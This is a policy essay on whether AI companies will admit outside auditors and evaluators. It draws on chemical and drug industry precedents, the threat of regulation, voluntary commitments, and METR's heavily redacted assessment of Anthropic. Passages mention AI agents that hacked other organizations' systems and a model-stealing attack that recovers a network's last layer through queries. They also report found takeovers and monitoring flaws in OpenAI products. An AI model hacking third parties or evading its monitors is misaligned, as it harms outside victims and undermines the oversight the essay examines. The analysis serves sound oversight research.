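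The treaty also penalizes countries that stay out by restricting their chemical trade with members. Members may not trade chemicals on the first list, the most dangerous ones, with non-members, and since April 2000 the same ban has covered the second list, which includes thiodiglycol. Non-members can still buy chemicals on the third list, such as phosgene, which the plastics industry uses in large amounts, but they must certify how they will use them.

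In October 1996 Hungary became the 65th country to ratify the treaty, so it would take effect on April 29, 1997, with or without the US. If the US stayed out, American producers would face trade restrictions that their German and Japanese competitors would not. In 1997 the Chemical Manufacturers Association estimated that this would put as much as $600 million a year in US export sales at risk. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect.

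The estimate was only about 1% of the industry's roughly $60 billion in annual exports. The association was also lobbying for the treaty, so it had a reason to choose a high figure. It had supported the treaty for years before the trade ban became imminent, partly because producers wanted to distance themselves from poison gas after Western companies had supplied Iraq's weapons program in the 1980s. The threat to exports therefore can't explain why the industry first supported inspections, but it probably made companies lobby harder for them.

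Access continued after the political campaign ended, although US plants didn't receive their first inspectors until 2000 because the government was slow to pass the necessary rules. Before the Covid pandemic, the treaty's inspectorate in The Hague visited about 240 industrial sites a year worldwide.

### Why drug makers objected

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. From 1995 to 2001 its members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, short visits to randomly selected sites and investigations of suspected violations. PhRMA, the trade association for US research-based drug companies, opposed the routine visits. It was more open to investigations of specific accusations, provided member states first voted to allow them.

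Drug makers feared losing trade secrets. A company may spend years developing a microbe that produces a drug efficiently, and a thief needs only a few cells to grow more. The microbe's growing conditions can be just as valuable. Companies already admitted inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration, but those inspectors worked under American secrecy laws. An international team could include people from countries where rivals were based.

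The companies also doubted that visits could establish whether a site was making biological weapons. The equipment for making vaccines can also make such weapons, and a site may keep a dangerous microbe for legitimate research. An innocent company might therefore be unable to clear itself, and even an unfounded suspicion could damage a business that depends on doctors' and patients' trust.

In July 2001 the Bush administration rejected the draft protocol, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would endanger confidential business information and the country's biological defense work. The administration also worried about the effect on export controls. Since it had its own reasons to reject the draft, drug makers' opposition may not have been decisive.

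Other evidence suggests that companies' secrets could have been protected. Several governments, including Britain and Brazil, held practice visits at biological sites, and British officials reported that managed access could protect commercial information. Amy Smithson, an arms control researcher, criticized the protocol's technical basis in *House of Cards* (2001). She also brought together US industry experts, who set out in *Compliance Through Science* (2002) how monitoring might work. So some people in the industry saw this protocol's design as the problem and thought better inspections might work.

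### Would data centers be more like chemical or drug plants?

Inspectors can often check a chemical plant without learning its most valuable secrets. They can test for a banned substance and compare the amount of an ingredient that came in with the amount of product that went out. But at a drug plant, the secret may be a microbe that inspectors might have to examine to know what the plant makes.

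Inspecting a data center could resemble inspecting a chemical plant or a biological facility, depending on what the treaty limits. If inspectors only count chips and measure electricity, they can work much as they would at a chemical plant. If they need to know which model the chips are training, the evidence may be close to the model's weights, and stolen weights are as easy to copy as a stolen microbe is to grow. Some managed access methods would still work. Inspectors could choose racks of chips at random, and software could report only whether a job matches the company's declaration, much as a chemical test reports only whether a listed substance is present.

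If the US stayed out, its chemical makers faced a ban on part of their trade, but its drug makers did not, because the biological protocol contained no comparable ban on trade with non-members. Staying out might even have helped the drug makers, because their US factories would have avoided visits that foreign rivals had to accept. AI companies could lose a lot if countries agreed to sell advanced chips only to places that admit inspectors. But no such agreement exists, and most frontier developers are in the US and China, so a group without those two countries would have much less bargaining power. Excluding OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would also hurt European businesses, which would have fewer good alternatives than chemical buyers had in 1997, when they could switch from an American supplier to a German one.

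The chemical and drug industries also had different roles in writing the rules. Chemical companies worked with negotiators for more than a decade and tested the inspections in their own plants. PhRMA also advised US officials, but mostly to limit a proposal it disliked, and American drug makers ran no similar trials. AI companies have had some influence in Europe. Independent experts wrote the Code, but the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promised model providers dedicated workshops. For data centers, companies and governments would first need to run trial inspections like those at chemical plants, which the work of evaluators embedded in company offices cannot replace.

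All three differences made inspections easier for chemical companies to accept, so these two cases can't show which mattered most. They do suggest that a trade penalty works best when inspectors can easily answer their question and companies have already held practice inspections.

Data centers also differ from both kinds of factory. Chemicals leave residues that inspectors may find days later, but a finished computation leaves little physical trace unless someone kept reliable logs. A company can move a training job to another site much faster than it can move a chemical plant. The chemical treaty lists substances for inspectors to look for, but no government has agreed to an equivalent list of forbidden computations.

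An even bigger difference is that the treaty banned something chemical companies didn't need to sell. They could support it and keep making inks, plastics and pesticides. A limit on training frontier AI would restrict the product that OpenAI and Anthropic depend on most, so they might resist inspections even if managed access protected all their secrets.

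## Heading off regulation

A company may be able to influence a rule on outside checks while lawmakers are still deciding. Once a country requires the checks, the company can only comply, pay the penalty or leave.

The argument for letting verifiers in before anyone requires it is that doing so saves the company money. A company that expects lawmakers to pass a costly rule can make that rule less likely, or milder, by granting access voluntarily, and this saves it more than the access costs.

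As a hypothetical example, suppose a company sees a 40% chance of a rule that would cost it 100, an expected loss of 40. If voluntary access lowers the chance to 25% and the cost to 80, the expected loss falls to 20. The company then gains from granting any access that costs less than 20.

The argument for granting access fails if the company doesn't expect a rule, if access doesn't impress lawmakers or if lobbying is cheaper. In May 2026 a draft White House order proposed a 90-day window for the government to review frontier models. Trump delayed signing it after industry pushback, and the version he signed allowed 30 days, according to PPC Land. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google welcomed the signed order. The industry seems to have won a milder rule by objecting to the draft, without offering verifiers anything.

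### When voluntary restraint pays

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, worked out when companies can prevent a rule by restraining themselves. Their example was pollution. In their model, companies first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers see the cuts and decide whether to campaign for a stricter rule. If they do, both sides lobby and the government sets a requirement. The companies then produce and sell their goods.

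To campaign, consumers have to inform themselves, find each other and agree on what to demand. They will settle for voluntary cuts if a campaign would gain them too little to justify that effort.

We can apply the same reasoning to AI with invented numbers. Each unit of access costs the companies 1 and is worth 1 to the public. If the companies volunteer nothing and the public campaigns, it wins a law requiring 60 units. The companies also spend 10 on lobbying, so they lose 70. If they have already volunteered some access, a campaign brings the total to 60 plus half of what they volunteered. For example, if they volunteer 30, a campaign would raise the total to 75. The public would gain 45, so it would campaign only if campaigning cost less than 45.

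| Cost of a campaign | Access needed to prevent it | What the companies do | Public's gain after costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 100 | Volunteer nothing and face a law requiring 60 | 50 |
| 30 | 60 | Volunteer 60 | 60 |
| 45 | 30 | Volunteer 30 | 30 |
| 60 or more | 0 | Volunteer nothing, and no law follows | 0 |

When a campaign costs only 10, the companies would have to volunteer 100 to prevent it, so they prefer to lose 70 under the law. When a campaign costs 60 or more, the public poses no threat, so the companies offer nothing. They volunteer access only between these extremes, where the public does better than it would by campaigning. If a campaign costs 30, for example, the public gets 60 without campaigning, whereas a law would leave it with 30 after costs.

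Maxwell and colleagues prove a more general version of this result, provided that one side's lobbying doesn't much change how well the other side's lobbying works. They also show that companies can prevent a rule in fewer cases when they can't coordinate, because each would rather leave the cuts to the others.

The model assumes that consumers can observe the cuts and that companies can't reverse them, for instance because they have rebuilt their factories. Neither assumption fits AI well, because outsiders struggle to judge how much access a verifier has, and a company can let a pilot program lapse. A public that understood this would have good reason to keep campaigning for a law.

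Maxwell and colleagues tested their theory on 17 toxic chemicals whose releases US law did not limit at the time. A new law had just made companies report these releases, which made campaigning easier, and releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. The researchers measured the threat of regulation in each state by membership per person in two environmental groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council. States with higher membership rates had lower releases per dollar of goods shipped and made larger cuts. The researchers allowed for the possibility that pollution affected membership. In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to cut releases of the same 17 chemicals voluntarily, which companies may have taken as a warning. Releases of those chemicals fell by 42% over the next three years, compared with 22% for other reported chemicals.

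Membership in environmental groups is an imperfect measure of the threat of regulation, because these groups can also put pressure on companies in other ways. Innes and Sam (2008) list several other reasons for voluntary pollution cuts, including avoiding boycotts, future liability and frequent inspections. The evidence shows that companies polluted less where environmentalists were stronger, but not how much of the difference came from fear of new rules.

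### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included having outside experts red-team their major new models, sharing information about risks with governments, and rewarding outsiders who reported faults. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

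The commitments didn't prevent a binding measure. In October 2023 Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report the results of their safety tests to the government. The order might have been stricter without the commitments, but there is no good way to check. Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined what the 16 companies had done by the end of 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 indicators and gave each company a point for every indicator its own public documents showed it had met. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

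Companies varied in how well they met the commitments most relevant to outside review. Eight of the 16 showed that outsiders had red-teamed their models, but Amazon and Microsoft did not. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. Companies scored an average of 34% on rewarding outsiders who report faults, and eight scored zero.

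A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company may have kept a promise without publicizing it. The scores also can't show what the companies would have done without the commitments. Wang and colleagues criticize the White House for not creating a way to monitor compliance and recommend that companies report what they changed because of a pledge.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, scored highest, averaging 74% compared with 41% for the other ten companies. This fits the prediction that companies volunteer more when they can coordinate. But the members include the leading frontier developers, and several of the other companies built few models to which the commitments would apply.

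California provided a more direct test in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to hire outside auditors every year from 2026. OpenAI opposed it and argued that the federal government should handle the risks from such models. OpenAI and Anthropic announced their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute on August 29, just as the legislature was passing the bill. Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later. His main stated objection was that it focused on the size and cost of models instead of how people used them. The timing of the agreements is consistent with the idea that companies offer access to avoid regulation, but the companies had presumably been negotiating for some time, and Anthropic had by then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

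### From the breach to the White House accord

On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach, members of Congress introduced two bills on frontier AI. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful system after an incident. A company that defied an emergency order could face penalties of $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would require outside audits. Its sponsors had published an earlier version in June, so the breach can't have been their original reason for proposing it.

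Neither threat was immediate. On September 17, Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that none of the bills had reached the House floor. OpenAI had already called for mandatory national rules on September 9, and Amodei had promised embedded evaluators in his September 12 essay. Altman soon promised to do the same.

On September 29, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

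The one-page accord describes four layers of control. A company sets up safeguards and monitoring, an internal team checks whether they work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too, and a board committee receives reports from both the team and the auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The outside auditor assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection systems work as intended, so it could approve controls that work perfectly but address the wrong risks.

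Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal duty (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord leaves open the possibility that governments will later turn its measures into law, and the signatories could influence what such a law would require because they agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The meetings might also make it harder for a company to leave the burden of granting access to its rivals.

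Thomas Lyon, one of the three economists behind the pollution model, proposed in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (2000) that agreements like this may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition rules out something stronger. This explains the accord at least as well as a threat of regulation does, since Trump supported rapid AI development and Congress was not close to passing an audit law. The companies may have signed because the accord required little of them and the president wanted it.

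### Accepting one rule to avoid others

A company can also support a federal rule to avoid stricter state rules. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to undergo ongoing assessments by licensed "independent verification organizations", according to the bill tracker BillTrack50. The government could revoke the license of a verifier that did poor work, according to Fathom (2026), which sponsored SB 813 in California. The secretary of commerce could restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and a company that disobeyed could face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026).

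In return, the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. This could affect Illinois, where SB 315 provides for audits of frontier developers from 2028. A company that expects several states to write different audit rules might prefer one federal audit, even a demanding one. OpenAI endorsed the FRONTIER Act's outside audits but not the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

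This deal is now in doubt. On November 19 Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, proposed letting states keep laws more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If OpenAI stops supporting federal audits after this change, relief from state rules was probably a large part of its motive, while continued support would make other motives more plausible.

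If audits begin in Illinois in 2028 as planned, companies can't prevent them by granting access voluntarily before then. But they can use their pilots to influence what auditors will consider normal, such as how many employees an auditor may interview.

### Timing and motive

Anthropic and OpenAI made their promises while audit bills were before Congress, as one would expect if they hoped to head off regulation. But the breach had also damaged OpenAI's reputation and exposed it to lawsuits, so the timing doesn't show which of these motives mattered. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into AI labs, which Tom's Guide mentions, is even harder to interpret as a motive, because it's not publicly known whether Amodei or Altman knew about it when they made their promises. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the breach, but an official confirmed it only on September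 30.

As far as is publicly known, only Anthropic and OpenAI had announced embedded evaluators by late November. The threat of legislation can't by itself explain why these two went further, because Google, Meta and xAI faced the same threat. The FRONTIER Act applies to developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, according to the bill text from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, so it would probably cover all five companies. Google, Meta and xAI may have been relying on the other two to placate lawmakers. Or Anthropic and OpenAI may have acted because their own agents had broken into other organizations' systems.

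Anthropic's record also fits poorly with a simple wish to avoid regulation. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei's June 2026 essay, asked for more of it. According to The Decoder, he wanted qualified outsiders to test models for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He also wanted a government agency to be able to block or withdraw dangerous models, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground unsafe aircraft. Anthropic had already supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. A company that only wanted to head off regulation would be unlikely to ask for an agency that could stop it from selling its product.

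Amodei may simply believe that AI is dangerous enough to need such rules. The newsletter writer saanyaojha notes in *Dario's Treebeard Problem* that Amodei made similar arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead, so Anthropic's current lead can't be his only reason. But Anthropic could also benefit, because a law based on what it already does would cost it less than one based on someone else's practices.

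Critics also suspect that leading companies want rules that burden smaller rivals. To prevent this, SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply many of their requirements only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, although startups dispute that this spares them, according to Lawfare. The threshold makes it less likely that Anthropic supported the laws to hurt startups. It does less to protect mid-sized developers, because the cost of an audit would burden a company with $600 million in revenue much more than it would burden OpenAI.

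### What happened under Responsible Care

In 1988, the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted a large voluntary program called Responsible Care, four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to commit to codes on pollution, safety and other matters. For years the program did not require outside certification and had no explicit penalties for members that fell short. Maxwell and colleagues cite a report that Union Carbide used the program as a reason to refuse stricter environmental practices.

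In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared toxic releases from members' and non-members' plants between 1987 and 1996, adjusting for plant size and type of business. Companies that joined already tended to pollute more than similar companies, and after the program started, members improved more slowly than non-members.

Since dirtier companies were more likely to join, simply comparing members with non-members could make the program look worse than it was. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), which covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants owned by non-members. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference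 equaled roughly four years of progress.

The program seems to have worked better against accidents. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), the same two economists estimated that it reduced the likelihood of accidents by about 69%. One possible reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while toxic releases mostly harm its neighbors. If so, AI companies may be more willing to act on a verifier's warning that someone could steal their models than on a warning about risks to the public.

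These results are consistent with the evidence that a threat of regulation reduces pollution. The threat may have led the whole industry to cut pollution, while membership gave some companies a cheaper way to look responsible. Lawmakers who see that a company has joined a program therefore still need to know what the company has done.

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied when companies keep such promises in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010). They used data from 1993 to 2003 on US facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, some of which had committed to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely monitored them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through.

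AI companies have made many of their promises under political pressure, and regulators rarely inspect them. If Short and Toffel's findings carry over, the threat of a law may lead companies to make promises but do little to make them follow through. The comparison is loose, though, because a factory threatened with a fine faces a more specific danger than an AI company watching a bill in Congress.

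### If the threat fades

A company that grants access to avoid a rule has less reason to keep granting it once the rule becomes unlikely. In the example at the start of this section, access halved an expected loss of 40, saving the company 20. If the chance of a rule without access falls from 40% to 10%, the expected loss falls to 10, and halving it saves 5. Access that costs 12 is worthwhile in the first case but not in the second. The incentive also ends if lawmakers pass the rule, because the company must then give the access the law requires, and offering more can no longer prevent the rule.

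The threat of regulation in the US seems to be growing for now. In November 2026 Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting a bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure. But Trump can veto such a bill, and the Democrats' 56 Senate seats are well short of the two-thirds needed to override him.

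OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with the US government's testers even after an earlier threat of regulation had passed, when Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and Trump rescinded Biden's order. That access mostly involved testing models, and the companies got free expert help in return. Opening internal records and letting evaluators question staff is a greater burden, so a company would be most likely to cut those kinds of access.

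The next year should provide a better test of whether fear of regulation is a strong motive. If it is, Google, Meta and xAI will probably offer deeper access as the new Congress takes up audit bills, and OpenAI and Transluce will probably go ahead with the broader assessment they plan for early 2027.

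## Trade secrets and security

An AI company that would benefit from outside verification may still decide that giving access is too risky. Companies often cite trade secrets and security as reasons for restricting access, but these terms cover three separate worries. A verifier might take know-how to a rival. A published report might reveal something useful to rivals even if the verifier is discreet. And access might enable theft or lead to an accident. These worries call for different protections. For example, a confidentiality agreement can deter a verifier from talking to a rival, but it won't stop a hacker from breaking into the verifier's computers.

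### Evaluators who work with rivals

AI companies fear that evaluators working on their premises could take proprietary information to competitors, according to Reuters. Even without copying any files, an evaluator who learns that an expensive training method failed could save a rival months of work by telling them about it.

In the US, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it is valuable because others don't know it. A company keeps this protection when it shows a secret to a verifier who has agreed to confidentiality. It loses the protection if it shows the secret to people who have no duty to keep it confidential, as the Supreme Court explained in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984).

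That case also concerned outside review, since Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data on its pesticides. The court held that the government might owe compensation for disclosing data that Monsanto had submitted while the law promised confidentiality. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted after Congress changed the law to allow disclosure, because it then knew the terms. A law requiring outside checks on AI could likewise set in advance what verifiers may publish, which they would otherwise have to negotiate with the company.

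Trade secret law gives AI companies a good reason to insist on confidentiality agreements and to record who saw what. Without these precautions, someone they later sued for theft could argue that they hadn't taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. But the law gives them little reason to refuse access altogether, since companies routinely share secrets with suppliers, cloud providers and accountants under such agreements.

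Trade secret law is less helpful after a leak. The company has to show that a rival used its secret, and a rival that worked out the same method independently has done nothing wrong. AI companies often pursue similar ideas at the same time, so a court may struggle to distinguish copying from independent work. Companies therefore have a reason to limit what evaluators see.

Federal law also limits what a confidentiality agreement can forbid. An individual may disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. This gives less protection to an evaluator who discovers a dangerous model than to one who discovers a crime, because developing a dangerous model is often legal.

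The best-known theft cases involve employees. In March 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing more than 500 files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centers. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Employees can also lawfully leave for a rival, because California, where most leading US developers have their headquarters, bars nearly all noncompete agreements. Compared with thousands of such employees, six evaluators add little risk. But evaluators may go back and forth between companies, which employees can't do, so companies have some reason to worry. There seems to be no public case of an AI evaluator passing secrets to a rival, though a leak of remembered know-how would be hard to detect.

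### The dispute over editorial control

Days after Amodei promised evaluators they could publish without editorial control, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence". Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control as late as October 5. One of its sources said the measures under discussion included having company employees observe embedded teams. Another idea was to stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

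Reuters also saw a contract with a clause that AI companies already use with some evaluators. The clause can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information in their reports without the company's consent. Technology companies commonly use such clauses, and their effect depends on how the contract defines "confidential". An evaluator can still publish most findings if the definition covers only technical recipes, but a definition that covers everything not already public lets the company block almost any finding that depends on inside access.

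Neither company's reply fully contradicts Reuters' sources. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted to approve reports by new evaluators while those evaluators learned how its models operate. OpenAI said that it redacts only confidential information and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. But a company with a broad right to redact can control much of a report even without a right to approve it.

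By October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed, and a week later the company announced terms that gave it no veto over METR's findings. METR had just proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Such interviews would be hard to combine with company observers, because an employee is less likely to criticize a manager's decision while a colleague listens.

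Information that companies consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risks, a person with knowledge of earlier dealings told Reuters. Suppose a company speeds up its research by having AI agents run most of its experiments. Details of the method would be valuable to a rival, but an evaluator would need to describe it to explain how much control the company's researchers still have.

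### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR faced this problem when it investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It published its findings on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The project ran from August 12 to October 29 and occupied the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time METR researchers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The researchers interviewed roughly 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on training compute, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models. They also had free access to Anthropic's models, which they used mostly for data analysis.

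*Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that METR called its access to internal data "unprecedented". However, METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The project began before Anthropic promised embedded evaluators and was separate from that program.

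METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but considered this very uncertain and said the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, progress on Anthropic's index of benchmark scores since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

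METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. It found no convincing evidence that a bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, would take effect within the next 12 months.

Anthropic received a full report of about 100 pages and had the right to redact any non-public information from the public version. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR noted that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

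The gaps affect some of the most important conclusions. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. That analysis matters a great deal for predicting whether progress will keep accelerating. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the assessment and had little confidence in its conclusion. ETV Bharat adds that the redactions limited METR's ability to share more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

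METR wrote that "the public must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal". This reliance is especially concerning because much of the evidence that readers couldn't see had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure what to make of it. Other experts might have noticed something that METR and Anthropic missed. If the evidence had been clear, a reader who trusted METR would have lost little by not seeing it.

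### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he said that explaining exactly what was driving the speedup would reveal commercially sensitive information. He added that it "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He called this a tradeoff and thought Anthropic had made the right call, though he said it was still weighing the pros and cons.

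Rivals can learn from small disclosures. When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it hid the model's raw reasoning, partly for competitive reasons. But it published charts showing that the model did better with more reinforcement learning and more time to think. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, an open model with comparable scores. DeepSeek may already have been working on this approach, but anyone who saw the charts could see it was worth pursuing. Other companies may similarly learn from METR's main finding that using AI for research seems worthwhile.

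McCandlish's safety argument is reasonable, but Anthropic also had a commercial interest in making the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell how much each reason counted. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public later that month. The company could partly address the problem by showing the full report, under the same confidentiality terms, to a government institute or a second group of evaluators, who could check METR's reasoning without revealing the redacted details to rivals.

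Another disclosure by METR is harder to describe as a roadmap. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI had sped up research significantly but had not doubled its pace. The private version put the central estimate at slightly under a factor of two, and Anthropic thought that if this figure was wrong, it was probably too high. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

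The added sentence would have shown the public how unsure Anthropic was without telling rivals anything about how to speed up their research. METR said the public report understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public learned about this difference because METR had read both versions of the report and could publish its conclusion.

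METR's readers lost much less to earlier redactions. Lucas Sato of METR listed what it had removed from its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5: details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. He said none of this affected METR's conclusions. METR also said in the Frontier Risk Report that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. In November, however, METR was studying how a company improves its models, which is among the most valuable things the company knows. As evaluators examine companies in more depth, they may be able to publish a smaller share of the evidence behind their conclusions.

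Redaction also makes a company more willing to grant deeper access, because it limits what a report reveals. If Anthropic had been unable to redact anything, it might not have let METR see the data. The public still learned about the faster progress and about unreleased models from the redacted report, so it was much better than no report. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had said that the company couldn't publish some sensitive information, such as details of compute and training, but that evaluators would see it and "share evidence and reasoned conclusions" about risk. The November report fell short of this because it gave readers the conclusions without most of the best evidence.

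In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in her own name, had already argued that conclusions alone aren't enough. She says researchers have no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standardized safety claims that a verifier could simply confirm or reject. Accounting has established rules for what it means to approve a company's books, but no such rules exist for loss of control to AI, and researchers will have trouble developing them if they can't see the evidence behind each other's judgments.

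### Thieves and accidents

Even a company that trusts an evaluator completely may worry that someone might steal the evaluator's password. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) maps such risks for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank. It draws on three workshops and consultations with a total of 39 experts. Google, which has an interest in how much access evaluators get, supported the project.

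Their matrix compares six types of access, ranging from sending a model queries to inspecting its internals, its training data or the computers it runs on. For each type, it rates the severity of seven categories of risk:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure of information
- stolen credentials
- access that continues after it should have ended

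"Security" is too vague a reason to refuse all access, because the risks depend on the type of access. An evaluator who can only send queries can't copy the model's weights, and neither can a thief who steals the evaluator's login. The thief could still collect the model's answers to train an imitation. If the evaluator was testing a version without safeguards, the thief could also ask the model for help with an attack. A company can reduce both risks without refusing the test by limiting the number of queries and closing the account when the test ends.

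Somewhat deeper access can reveal details of a model's design. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues worked out the width of models' networks from information about the probabilities the models assign to possible next words. A model's last layer turns a list of numbers, whose length is the network's width, into a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. If the list has 4,000 numbers and the vocabulary has 100,000 entries, the 100,000 scores can vary in only 4,000 independent ways. Someone who collects more than 4,000 full sets of scores can therefore work out the width.

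"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" (2024) describes an attack that recovered the entire last layer of two older, smaller OpenAI models for less than $20. A thief would still need all the other layers to run a copy. But the attack also revealed each model's width, the size of its internal vectors. Width is part of a model's architecture, which Anthropic generally doesn't share even with METR, an outside evaluator.

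Evaluators may also be easier to attack than the companies they check. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key that gave it paid access to public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. They failed, and METR believes no one obtained sensitive information in either incident. It called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security.

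Hacking tests also create a risk of accidents, because a model asked to attack something may attack a real target if testers isolate it badly. After the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, developers have good reason to require tighter isolation and closer monitoring of these tests, including those run by outsiders. METR's initial scan of its own evaluations for similar incidents found no evidence that an agent had hacked a third party.

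Refusing outside testers avoids the risk that they will leak a weakness, but it can also make a company less secure, because the weakness may remain until someone else finds it. METR and Redwood found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring system during their summer visit, and the US government's testers had earlier found a way to take over ChatGPT Agent.

### What a data center visit exposes

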